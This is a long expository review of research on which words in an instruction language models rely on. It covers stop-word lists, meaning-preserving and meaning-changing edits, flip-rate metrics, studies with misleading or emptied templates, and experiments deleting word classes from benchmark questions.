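# Which Words in an Instruction Matter to a Language Model

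## The words in an instruction and the ways researchers alter them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text in reply. For some years, researchers have deleted, misspelled and swapped words in instructions to find out which ones the reply depends on. They do this partly because people type badly and leave words out. They also want to know whether a model that answers correctly worked out the task or relied on two or three words that usually go with that answer, which they can't tell from the answer alone.

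The prompt is everything a model receives before it answers. The instruction is the part of the prompt that sets the task. In a request to summarise a letter, the letter is part of the prompt but not part of the instruction. Models read text in units called tokens. A common word is often a single token, while rarer words and most misspelled ones split into several.

An instruction might read "List the three largest cities in France that are not on the coast." The answer by population is Paris, Lyon and Toulouse. Marseille is larger than Lyon but doesn't qualify because it is on the Mediterranean.

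### Function words, content words, stop words and key task words

Function words ("the", "of", "and", "must") give a sentence its grammatical structure, and content words name things, actions and qualities. English has only about 150 function words, but they make up roughly half the words in ordinary text. In the instruction about French cities, "the", "in", "that", "are", "not" and "on" are function words, while "list", "largest", "cities", "France" and "coast" are content words. "Three" doesn't fit well in either group.

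Stop words are very common words on a fixed list that a program deletes before processing a text. They don't correspond exactly to any grammatical category. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (Dickinson, 2026) traces the practice to document search. In the late 1950s, Hans Peter Luhn of IBM argued that very common words do little to distinguish one document from another, and removing them also shrank the files by 30 to 50%. Neither reason concerned whether a program could still classify the text correctly without these words. The practice spread anyway, and according to *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models* (2022), computational linguists have mostly treated function words as stop words.

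There is no agreed list of stop words. *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages* (Nothman, Qin and Yurchak, 2018) compares 52 English lists, which range from 24 to 988 words. Together they contain 2,066 different words, of which only 64 appear on more than 80% of the lists and 807 appear on just one. Most of the lists include "not", but only one includes "n't", which some tools produce by splitting "aren't" into "are" and "n't". A program that removes stop words could therefore delete the negation in "are not on the coast" and keep it in "aren't on the coast".

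Stop-word lists differ in which words they remove from the instruction about France. The list from Snowball, a set of tools for reducing words to their stems, contains all six function words but not "three", so it leaves "List three largest cities France coast". An older version of *stop_words.py*, the list in the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, removes "three" as well. It also contains "describe", "find", "name", "show" and "give", so it would remove both the verb and the number from an instruction that began "Name the three largest cities".

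A key task word is a word of any class whose change alters the correct answer, so key task words do not match any one of these groups. In the example, "three", "largest", "cities", "France", "not" and "coast" all qualify, though "not" is also a function word and a stop word on most lists. *A Comparative Survey of Recent Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2019) includes the question "What was the best movie of each genre?", in which the stop words "of each" mean that a database must group the films by genre before it selects the best in each. Dickinson points to the American Constitution, which has a Privileges and Immunities Clause and a separate Privileges or Immunities Clause. Removing the words on a standard stop list reduces both names to "privileges immunities".

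Stop lists are obsolete for language models, which read prompts with the stop words left in. Researchers who delete stop words from an instruction do so as an experiment, and how to interpret the result depends on which stop list they used.

### What a reader should do with each edit

| Edit | Resulting instruction | What a reader who understood it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Misspell words | "Lsit the three largset cities in Frnace that are not on the caost." | Answer Paris, Lyon and Toulouse, as before |
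| Strip the stop words | "List three largest cities France coast" | Probably name coastal cities (Marseille, Nice, Toulon), or ask |
| Delete "cities" | "List the three largest in France that are not on the coast." | Guess that cities are meant, or ask: the largest what? |
| Swap "largest" for "smallest" | "List the three smallest cities in France that are not on the coast." | Give a different answer, perhaps after asking what counts as a city |
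| Change "three" to "two" | "List the two largest cities in France that are not on the coast." | Answer Paris and Lyon |

The misspelled version is a meaning-preserving edit because the correct answer stays the same and a reader can still recover it. Swapping "largest" or changing "three" is a meaning-changing edit. Experiments go wrong on the rows in between. Stripping stop words would preserve the meaning of "List the three largest cities in France", but here it removes the "not", and what is left reads most naturally as a request for cities on the coast. A model that still replies Paris, Lyon and Toulouse, perhaps because it ignored "coast", has correctly answered the original instruction but not the one it received. An experimenter who scored the reply against the original answer would record a success.

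Deleting "cities" is less clear-cut. The missing word could be "lakes" or "airports", although "cities" is a fair guess, and neither guessing nor asking shows a failure to understand.

The size of an edit doesn't show how much it changes the task either. Changing one letter can turn "not" into "now", which reverses the task, and a spelling checker won't catch the error.

Results from meaning-changing edits are also difficult to interpret because the new task may be harder than the old one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it correctly gave 622.4. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. GPT-4 had not ignored the new numbers, since its answer was much closer to 490.2 than to 622.4, but it was worse at a calculation that seldom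 appears in its training text. Similarly, a model that gets the smallest French cities wrong may have processed "smallest" correctly but lack information about small French cities.

### The two-sided standard

The table implies that answers should stay the same when an edit preserves meaning and change to the new correct answer when an edit alters it. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, included tests for both in CheckList, a method for testing language software. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as typing "thakns" for "thanks", and expects the same output. A directional test makes a change that should matter and checks that the output changes in the right direction. For example, after someone adds "You are lame." to a message directed at an airline, the program should not rate the message as more positive.

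One system can have quite different failure rates on the two kinds of test. Ribeiro and colleagues tested Google's commercial sentiment-rating service in November 2019. It classified 10.2% of messages differently after two neighbouring letters were swapped, and failed the test with added insults on 34.6%. BERT, an earlier language model, failed the letter-swap test on 5.2% of messages and the added-insult test on 0.0%.

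Researchers need both edits that preserve an instruction's meaning and edits that change it, because a program can pass either kind of test without following the instruction. A program that replies "Paris, Lyon, Toulouse" to anything containing "France" gives the same answer after nearly every misspelling or deleted stop word, so it would look flawless if researchers made only meaning-preserving edits. It would fail when "largest" became "smallest", because its answer would still be the same. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) raises the same problem for ethical vignettes, where a model that produced the same generic text for every case would score as perfectly invariant. A program that gives a random answer whenever the wording differs would pass a test that only checks whether the answer changes when "largest" becomes "smallest", but it would fail when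 a misspelling changed its answer too.

A language model should respond to some changes in wording but not to others. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) illustrates this with a calculator. It should give different results for different sums, but it is broken if it returns 5 for "2+2" because the user has typed "I really need this to equal 5".

Researchers vary in how carefully they check whether an edit should leave the right answer unchanged. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of medical advice, had clinicians judge both versions of each case and analyzed only the cases where their majority verdict stayed the same. GPT-4o's score on one of the questions still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the patient's message took on an uncertain tone. The clinicians' check makes this much better evidence than a drop after a rewrite that merely looks harmless. *perturber* (2026), which describes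 a tool for making such edits, used another language model as the judge. It lists twelve edits that the judge rated as equivalent but that turned a right answer wrong. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that such flips happen but not how often.

### Accuracy drop and flip rate

Researchers often measure an edit's effect with two numbers, the accuracy drop and the flip rate. The accuracy drop is the share of items a model gets right with the original wording minus the share it gets right after the edit. The flip rate is the share of items on which the edit changes the model's answer, although some researchers count only the items where a right answer becomes wrong.

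An edit can change many of a model's answers without changing its accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and after an edit 8 of those turn wrong while 8 of the other 20 turn right. The accuracy drop is zero, but the flip rate, the share of answers that changed, is at least 16%. It would be higher if some wrong answers had changed into other wrong answers.

Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, tie the flip rate to the two-sided standard. They grade each edit from 0 (the meaning survives, or the change does not touch the reasoning) to 3 (the edit clearly shifts support to another of the listed answers), and compute the flip rate separately for each strength *s*:

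$$FR(s) = \frac{\text{items with an edit of strength } s \text{ on which the answer changed}}{\text{all items with an edit of strength } s}$$

A good model has a low FR(0) and a high FR(3), and the difference FR(3) − FR(0) combines the two into one score. The four models they tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and dated from 2023 and 2024. Nearly all had a high FR(3) when the edit was to the question, but FR(0) often exceeded 20%, meaning that an edit that should have made no difference changed the answer on more than one question in five. The single score is convenient but hides which kind of error a model makes. A model with an FR(3) of 90% and an FR(0) of 30% scores the same as one with 60% and 0%, though the first more often changes its answer when it shouldn't and the second more often fails to change it when it should. FR(3) also counts changes to a wrong answer.

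Flip rate and accuracy both need a chance baseline. A model that guesses among four options repeats its earlier guess a quarter of the time, so it flips on 75% of items whatever the edit. A high flip rate under meaning-changing edits may therefore only reflect guessing. Guessing also sets a floor of about 25% on accuracy for four-option questions. A model that starts at 30% can lose only about five points before it reaches chance, so a small drop is not very informative.

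Run-to-run variation matters just as much. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, and *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) notes that this happens even in hosted settings that should be deterministic. To account for this variation, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) treats a model as a source of random outputs and defines the effect of an edit as the distance between the output distributions for the original and edited prompts. Measuring that distance requires more than one answer to each prompt.

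The amount of variation depends on the model. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), the flip rate between two runs was 5.37%, and the number of flips per model ranged from none for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) found less variation in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*. They used 150 tasks in which a model has to turn a request into a call to a piece of software. They ran each task ten times at temperature 0, the setting that should always select the most probable token. The outcome varied across the ten runs on 0.7% of tasks for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

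They then tried four harmless rewordings, such as an added reminder to use the tools provided, and average accuracy changed by no more than about two points for any model. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the task-by-task figures imply that results differed on roughly 3 to 4% of tasks between two rewordings, against about 1% between two identical runs, so the wording did have an effect. For Llama 3.3 70B, rewording the request changed the results about as much as sending the same request again, with differences on 0.3 to 1.7% of tasks between two rewordings and about 1% between two identical runs.

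### Question-answering networks in 2018

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) is an early study that shows most of these issues. It examined three neural networks, each built only to answer questions about one kind of material: pictures, tables or passages of text. To find which words mattered, the researchers moved in small steps from an empty question to the real one and added up each word's contribution to the probability of the answer.

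The table network, Neural Programmer, turned a question into a short series of operations, such as "first", "next" or "max", and applied them to the table. Some of these operations depended on words that should matter little. In "what ethnicity is at the top?" the word "at" triggered the operation "next", and without "at" the network selected a different operation and got the answer wrong. When Mudrakarta and colleagues removed stop words from the questions, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.5%.

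The researchers chose the stop words by hand because a standard list included words like "after", which are essential to questions such as "who ranked right after turkey?" This makes it fairer to assume that deleting the words preserved a question's meaning. But they edited only questions that the network had first answered correctly, so accuracy could only go down. The five-point drop therefore counts only right answers that turned wrong, about 15% of all the right answers.

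The picture network met neither part of the standard. Putting an empty phrase such as "in not a lot of words" before the question cut its accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5%, although a person would answer as before. When the researchers replaced the subject of the question with an unrelated noun such as "childhood" or "tweet", the network gave the same answer on 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right. It also answered "very" both when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were and when asked how spherical they were. Some of the altered questions made no sense, and the network could not reject them because it could only choose from 3,000 stock answers, but it still cannot have been using the subject much.

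Given only the picture and no question, the network kept 44.3% of its original accuracy. With every word of the question deleted except "color", it kept more than half. A researcher who deleted most of a question and saw half the accuracy remain might give the remaining words too much credit, because nearly all of that accuracy came from the picture.

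## Training models on misleading, irrelevant or emptied instructions

Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups gave language models instructions that were wrong, irrelevant or nearly empty, and the models' scores often barely fell. These experiments are the main reason people doubt that models use their instructions. In most of them, though, the models also had worked examples of the task, either in training or in the prompt. Someone who has seen enough examples can do a task without instructions, so these results are weak evidence about how much wording matters when a model has only the instruction.

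### Wrong questions about pairs of sentences

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, used natural language inference, a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" does not follow from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet". They wrote more than 30 templates, most of which add a fixed piece of text to the two sentences. The model had to answer "yes" or "no".

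Instructive templates contained the right question, such as whether we are "justified in saying that" the second sentence is true. Some misleading templates contained a related question, such as whether the second sentence paraphrases the first, and others an unrelated one, such as whether the text is French. Irrelevant templates added a remark about zoning laws or Japanese soup stock, and null templates added no text.

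Webson and Pavlick then fine-tuned the models, adjusting their internal parameters, on 4 to 256 labelled pairs. They used the same template in training and testing. The models were ALBERT (235 million parameters), T5 (770 million to 11 billion) and T0, a version of T5 that its makers had already trained on dozens of other tasks written as instructions, a method called instruction tuning. They could not fine-tune GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) because their access was limited, so they gave it up to 16 examples in the prompt instead.

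The models did not learn faster with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones, which suggests that instructions don't help them as they help people. After 32 examples, ALBERT had a median accuracy of 70.2% with instructive templates and 72.9% with irrelevant ones, and the 3-billion-parameter T0 had 75.5% and 76.0%. With only 4 examples, T0 did slightly better with instructive templates (68.1% against 65.3%), but by 128 examples the gap was under one point. Null templates did much worse, with 72.4% for T0 after 128 examples against 83.0% for instructive ones, so having some text helped even if it was irrelevant.

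Misleading templates lowered scores, but in no consistent pattern. After training on 32 examples, ALBERT lost about five points when the template's question was about a related task and none when it was about an unrelated one. T0 lost three points with the unrelated questions and almost none with the related ones.

Two details weaken the result a little. GPT-3's median was 65.3% with instructive templates and 61.0% with irrelevant ones. Webson and Pavlick see no practical difference here, and they base such judgements on the size of the gap rather than on significance tests. But four points is not so small when even the instructive templates put GPT-3 only about 15 points above chance, and they could afford only one run per template. The irrelevant templates also kept part of what an instruction normally conveys. Like most of the instructive ones, they put the second sentence in quotation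 marks and ended with a question mark. Without that punctuation, ALBERT and T0 did substantially worse on them, though T5 did not.

The words the models had to produce as answers mattered far more than the wording of the question. With ALBERT's best instructive template and 32 examples, reversing the answers, so that "no" meant the sentence follows and "yes" meant it doesn't, cut median accuracy by 22.2 points. T0 learned faster from the question 'Does the paragraph start with "the"?' with the answers "yes" and "no" than from the right question with the answers "cat" and "dog". Even "agree" and "disagree" slowed learning, although they fit the task about as well as "yes" and "no". *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports that newer instruction-tuned models also scored lower when the style of the answer labels changed but the meaning didn't.

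### The same templates without examples

Without any examples, most of these models did little better than chance whatever the template, so only T0's results could show whether the instruction made a difference. Those results were mixed. For the largest version, T0++ (11 billion parameters, trained on more tasks than the others), they look quite different from the results after fine-tuning. The table gives T0++'s mean accuracy for each kind of template. Guessing would score about 50%.

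| Kind of template | Sample text | No examples | After 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that…?" | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| Misleading, related task | "Can that be paraphrased as…?" | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Misleading, unrelated task | "Is this French?" | 63.5% | 80.3% |
| Irrelevant | "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities." | 57.7% | 82.1% |

With no examples, T0++ scored about 25 points lower when an irrelevant remark replaced the right question. After fine-tuning on 16 examples, it scored only one point lower. The most obvious explanation is that 16 examples were enough to show T0++ what the task was, so the instruction then made little difference.

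Some prompts gave odd results that the averages don't show. T0++ scored 77.6% when asked whether the text was grammatical, about the same as with "Are we justified in saying that…?" (77.3%). All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. But T0++ scored only 48.4% when asked whether the text was French. The 3-billion-parameter T0 scored almost the same with the right question (65.7%) as with an unrelated one (64.8%).

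Webson and Pavlick also thought T0++'s score of 72% was suspiciously high when the instruction was a remark about Middle English grammar, and found it hard to imagine a person doing as well. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested this with several hundred people recruited online. Each person saw one test item, with no feedback, before any others. People scored 79% with the Middle English remark, close to T0++ (83%) and GPT-4 (75%) on the same hand-picked, easy items. When people see two sentences and a choice of "yes" or "no", they guess that they should say whether one supports the other. Good scores with irrelevant instructions therefore don't show that a model failed to read them, which removes much of the 2021 argument. This objection doesn't apply to the misleading instructions, because people followed those.

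### Definitions reduced to a list of answers

Research in 2022 and 2023 moved from one task to hundreds. It used Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of about 1,600 language tasks, each with a written definition and some worked examples. Researchers train a model on some of these tasks and test it on others, including 119 in English.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on original, simplified and empty versions of the task definitions. For classification tasks, the simplified version kept only the permitted answers. For example, one task is to choose which of two possible middles makes a short story implausible, and its simplified definition is "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with free-text answers, the simplified version was blank.

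Models trained and tested on simplified definitions did almost as well as those given the original ones. When Kung and Peng repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, accuracy on classification tasks was 59.2% with original definitions and 56.6% with simplified ones. ROUGE-L scores on free-text tasks, which measure overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100, were 48.8 and 45.8. Removing the definition altogether did lower classification accuracy, which Kung and Peng attribute to losing the list of labels.

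They suspected that much of what models gain from instruction tuning is learning the output format, meaning which answers are permitted. Before training, T5 gave a permitted answer on only 27% of classification items and was right on 12.8%. After training on one example per task, it gave a permitted answer 97% of the time and was right on 43%. Picking a permitted answer at random is right 42.6% of the time, so the whole gain could have come from learning to reply "1" or "2" without learning which was correct. That would explain only the gain from the first example, though, because with 200 examples per task accuracy reached 52%, well above guessing.

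Kung and Peng also varied the worked example that accompanies the definition, either keeping it, removing it or replacing it with a "delusive" one, whose answer has the right form but is wrong. With up to 50 training items per task, models trained with delusive examples did almost as well as those trained with correct ones. With 200 items, they fell slightly behind. A delusive example at test time lowered every model's score, including that of the model trained without examples. The biggest losses were on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the example shows which relation to look for.

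The models in the experiment on definitions had two correct examples in every prompt, even when the definition was gone. Kung and Peng therefore showed that a definition adds little to two examples and a list of labels, which is a much smaller claim than that models don't follow instructions. Their test of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on a wide range of user-style requests, is also evidence against the larger claim. When Alpaca was given simplified definitions without further training, its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, though its accuracy on classification fell only from 45.1% to 41.7%.

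### Which parts of a definition a model uses

Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, broke the text of every definition down further, into eight types: the main description of the input, extra details about the input, the action to perform, mentions of the input within that action, the main description of the output, extra details about the output, the list of labels, and explanations of each label. They then removed one or more types throughout the collection, retrained the models and tested them on held-out tasks with the same types missing. Every prompt again contained two worked examples. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on classification tasks for two sizes of T5.

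| Removed from the definitions | T5, 770 million | T5, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| Extra details about input and output | 62.0 | 66.7 |
| Everything about the input | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| List of labels | 58.3 | 60.5 |
| Explanations of the labels | 57.4 | 61.3 |
| List and explanations of the labels | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| The whole definition | 53.5 | 55.6 |

For the larger model, removing the information about labels hurt performance as much as removing the entire definition. Removing the list of labels lowered performance by 15.9 points on tasks whose labels had not appeared in training, but did not lower it on tasks whose labels had. Removing the explanations of the labels hurt more when the labels were familiar (13.2 points against 6.1), perhaps because a label like "yes" means different things in different tasks.

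The larger model that Yin and colleagues tested used more of the definition than the smaller one. It lost six points on classification without descriptions of the input, and it also lost four points without the extra details. The smaller model improved without the input descriptions and did no worse without the extra details. Yin and colleagues' conclusion that input descriptions are unnecessary is therefore true only of the smaller model.

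They also wrote a program that deleted phrases from a definition as long as the model's score did not fall. For the larger T5, it removed 59% of the text, and the score on new examples of the same tasks rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The program kept 80% of the label explanations but only about a third of the main descriptions of the input. It often deleted even the main verb, but two worked examples usually show whether the task is to classify a text or to write one.

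Removing the label information also lowered the larger model's score by 5.6 points on free-text tasks, which have no labels. Yin and colleagues could not explain the drop. Retraining on different text changes a model in ways that go beyond the missing sentences, so a lower score in a retraining experiment doesn't always mean that the model would have used those sentences in the test.

### Damaged definitions, with and without examples

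Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions* by training T5 on intact definitions and damaging them only in the test. They ran most tests twice, once with the definition alone and once with two worked examples added. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over six kinds of task scored by exact match, such as judging whether a passage answers a question.

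| Edit to the definition | Definition alone | With two examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 52.6% |
| Delete stop words | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| Delete 5 to 10 random words | 34.4% | 51.5% |
| Insert 5 to 10 words | 35.2% | 51.7% |
| Replace 5 to 10 words | 35.6% | 50.5% |
| Shuffle all the words | 12.2% | 49.1% |
| Repeat a sentence | 37.9% | 51.9% |
| Shuffle the sentences | 38.2% | 51.7% |
| Use another task's definition | 1 to 3% on most kinds | 40.1% |

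With only the definition, deleting stop words lowered performance by about eight points, more than any other word-level edit except shuffling all the words. Deleting, inserting or replacing a handful of random words lowered it by four to six. This contradicts the idea that stop words are padding, but the comparison isn't quite fair because a definition is often a whole paragraph, and removing its stop words probably deletes many more than ten words.

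The damage also varied by task. Accuracy on word analogies fell from 19.7% to 7.6% when stop words were deleted, but only to 18.6% when random words were deleted instead. Definitions in this group use patterns such as "A: B. C: ?". If the stop list ignored capitals, it would have deleted the "A" as if it were the article, and losing that key task word would account for a good part of the drop. On grammar correction, one of six other kinds of task that Gu and colleagues scored with ROUGE-L, deleting stop words made almost no difference (83.1 before, 83.3 after).

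Adding two examples removed nearly all these differences. With them, deleting stop words lowered the score by 1.5 points, and shuffling every word lowered it by only 3.5. With the definition of some other task and two correct examples, the model did as well on average as with the correct definition and no examples. The wrong definition with examples did better than the right one alone on three of the six kinds of task, by a wide margin on word analogies, and worse on the other three, although Gu and colleagues write that it "mostly outperforms" the right one.

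They also tested a T5 with 11 billion parameters, but only with examples in the prompt, and saw occasional drops in performance. Its average losses over the same six kinds of task were larger than the smaller model's. Deleting stop words lowered its average score from 59.2% to 53.3%, and shuffling the words lowered it to 48.3%. The larger model depended more on the wording, as was also the case among the models that Yin and colleagues retrained. Examples can replace an instruction, but some models are still affected by the instruction's wording when the prompt includes both.

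### Models that already know the task

Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder (2025), in *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling*, studied sequence labelling, where a model picks out parts of a sentence and labels them, for instance as names of people or places. They fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters on thousands of labelled examples without any instruction. At test time they added the usual instruction, the same instruction with its tokens in random order, or a passage of unrelated text. A model that relies on the instruction's meaning should do badly with both the shuffled instruction and the unrelated text, while one that needs only the key words should still do well with the shuffled instruction.

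Adding an instruction lowered the scores of models trained without worked examples in their prompts, since they had never seen an instruction before. Models trained with examples in the prompt lost less, and the loss shrank as the number of examples rose. Dukić and colleagues conclude that instructions are largely unnecessary for good results after this kind of training. Dukić (2025) draws the same conclusion from the same experiment in his doctoral thesis, *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks*. Dukić and colleagues nonetheless end their paper by advising readers to keep the original instruction.

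These models probably needed little from an instruction. On a standard test of finding names in news reports, an instruction-tuned Gemma 7B scored 24.5 out of 100 with an instruction and no examples, while the base version of Gemma scored 93.2 after training on about 14,000 labelled sentences. The software also restricted every answer to the permitted labels. According to Yin and colleagues, the labels are the most useful part of a definition, so the models had that part whatever the prompt contained. The experiment shows that a specialised model can do without its instruction, but it can't show whether a general-purpose model ignores one. Even without fine-tuning, a model can rely on its familiarity with a task instead of reading the instruction, as with well-known coding problems.

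People behave in much the same way. In a small pilot, Webson and colleagues gave each student 32 pairs of sentences and one fixed instruction. After each answer, the experimenters told some students whether it was right, but always marked it as if the task were inference. One student who was told to judge paraphrases soon switched to judging inference. Another with the same instruction but no feedback kept judging paraphrases and scored much lower on inference. Two students who were asked about grammar also got feedback; one worked out the real task and the other stayed confused. Only eight students received feedback, so the pilot can't show how common this is. But the student who switched had read the instruction and followed the feedback that contradicted it.

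### Models given only an instruction

A fairer test of whether a model follows its instruction includes no examples and uses an instruction whose correct answer differs from the model's default answer. In their main experiment, Webson and colleagues chose pairs of sentences for which the misleading question and the inference question had opposite answers. When asked whether two sentences meant the same thing, people always answered that question, so they scored zero on inference. T0++ and GPT-4 gave the inference answer every time, and GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned version of T5, gave it 60% of the time. Over all ten misleading questions, GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) answered more like people than the other models, though its results varied a lot between questions.

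The prompts contained no examples, so examples can't have caused these failures. The failures are better evidence for the original doubt than most of the 2021 results.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran a similar test on newer Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They asked the models to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, to give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to return twice the answer to a sum. They counted a failure when a model gave the ordinary correct answer, and looked only at items that it got right under the ordinary instruction. This restriction separates ignoring the instruction from being unable to do the task, since a model that can't do a sum will get it wrong even if it ignores the request to double the answer.

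When the instruction asked for a wrong answer, the smallest model still gave the correct one on 95.7% of reading-comprehension questions for middle-school students, and the largest did so on 4.2%. On a set of grade-school science questions, the rate fell from 79.8% to 0.5%. A model that didn't understand the request and picked one of the four options at random would have given the correct answer about a quarter of the time. To give it on only one question in 200, the largest model must have worked out the correct answer and avoided it, so it used the part of the instruction asking for a wrong one.

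The improvement wasn't uniform. On one set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion-parameter model failed to double the answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter one, although it was better at the arithmetic. Mid-sized models followed some phrasings of the same request and ignored others. Farajidizaji and Raina tested only one family of models and had them answer without first working through the problem. Within that family, though, the behaviour that Webson and Pavlick described in 2021 is still easy to find in the smallest models but mostly absent from the largest.

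## Deleting function words and other word classes from prompts

When Gu and colleagues deleted the stop words from task definitions, their T5 model lost about eight points without worked examples and less than two with them. More recent experiments sort words by grammatical class and delete one class after another. Companies charge for every token in a prompt, and many of the researchers running these experiments want to save money rather than learn what models rely on. The two studies that deleted whole classes of words seem to disagree about how much damage this does, mainly because they measured different things.

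### The filters in *CAVEWOMAN*

In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) deleted words from questions according to their part of speech, which they identified with a program called a tagger. They applied four filters, each stricter than the last, to 11,465 questions from five benchmarks, and eight models answered the filtered questions. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a short passage. ARC-Easy (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) are multiple-choice. The researchers left intact the general instruction to answer the question "accurately and completely".

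The table shows what the filters do to the instruction about French cities.

| Filter | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keep everything | List the three largest cities in France that are not on the coast. |
| Telegraphic | Drop determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, "to" and modal verbs | List three largest cities France that are not coast. |
| Keywords | Keep only nouns, verbs and numbers | List three cities France are coast |
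| Nouns | Keep only nouns and numbers | three cities France coast |
| 15 words | Keep the first 15 words of the noun version | three cities France coast |

The tagger treats "not" as an adverb, so the telegraphic filter keeps it and the keyword filter removes it. The same happens to "largest". The telegraphic filter removes other negative words, because "no" is a determiner, "nor" is a conjunction and "without" is a preposition. It also removes "if", "than" and "each". The keyword version of the French instruction, like the version without stop words, reads as a request for cities on the coast, but Adeyemi and colleagues still marked every answer against the original question.

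Even the telegraphic filter can remove information that no reader could recover. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) gives the extreme example of Cinderella looking either for a slipper hidden in the castle or at one hidden by the castle. Without stop words, both sentences become "Cinderella looked slipper hidden castle".

In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins for her friends with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The telegraphic filter removes 16 of the problem's 52 words, most of which aren't needed. But the baking clause becomes "bakes muffins her friends day four", where the number of eggs looks like a date. After the last filter, the problem reads "Janet ducks 16 eggs day three breakfast morning muffins friends day four remainder farmers market". The price and the question are gone, so nobody could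 work out that the answer is $18. Adeyemi and colleagues' project page shows a different version of this filter, which cuts the original wording after 15 words, but that also loses the price and the question.

### Accuracy after each filter

The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models. Guessing would score about 50% on BoolQ, 25% on ARC-Easy and MMLU-STEM, and 20% on CommonsenseQA.

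| Benchmark | Model | Full question | Telegraphic | Keywords | Nouns | 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-5.4 | 90.8 | 82.8 | 41.5 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 89.8 | 74.4 | 22.1 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 41.2 | 25.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| BoolQ | GPT-4o | 81.5 | 74.1 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| BoolQ | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6 | 77.0 | 38.7 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Easy | GPT-5.4 | 90.5 | 56.1 | 24.5 | 12.7 | 5.5 |
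| ARC-Easy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.6 | 29.2 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.3 | 20.4 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| MMLU-STEM | GPT-5.4 | 62.7 | 44.2 | 20.0 | 10.6 | 2.7 |
| MMLU-STEM | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

At face value, models can do some tasks without function words but not without adjectives and adverbs. On GSM8K, the eight models' average score fell from 56.8% to 43.3% with the telegraphic filter and to 16.1% with the keyword filter. Small models lost more than larger ones with the telegraphic filter. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, lost 31 points on GSM8K and 17 on BoolQ.

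Many of these scores are too low to be explained by misunderstanding. A model that misread every BoolQ question but still replied "yes" or "no" would be right about half the time. Given only nouns and numbers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 5.5% of the time. If its guesses were right half the time, about nine in ten of its replies contained no answer that the scoring program could find. In some of those replies, the model may have asked what the question was.

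### Unreadable answers and shrinking output limits

The scoring program searched each reply for an answer in an expected form and marked the reply wrong if it found none. This was a problem even before any words were deleted. Adeyemi and colleagues ran two experiments. In one they filtered the questions, and in the other they left the questions alone and told the model to reply in a clipped style. In 45 of the 80 combinations of model, benchmark and experiment, the program found an answer in fewer than 95% of the replies to the unrestricted version. The lowest rate was 3.7%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CommonsenseQA. That accounts for the score of 1.0% in the table, and probably for the apparent improvement after the function words were removed.

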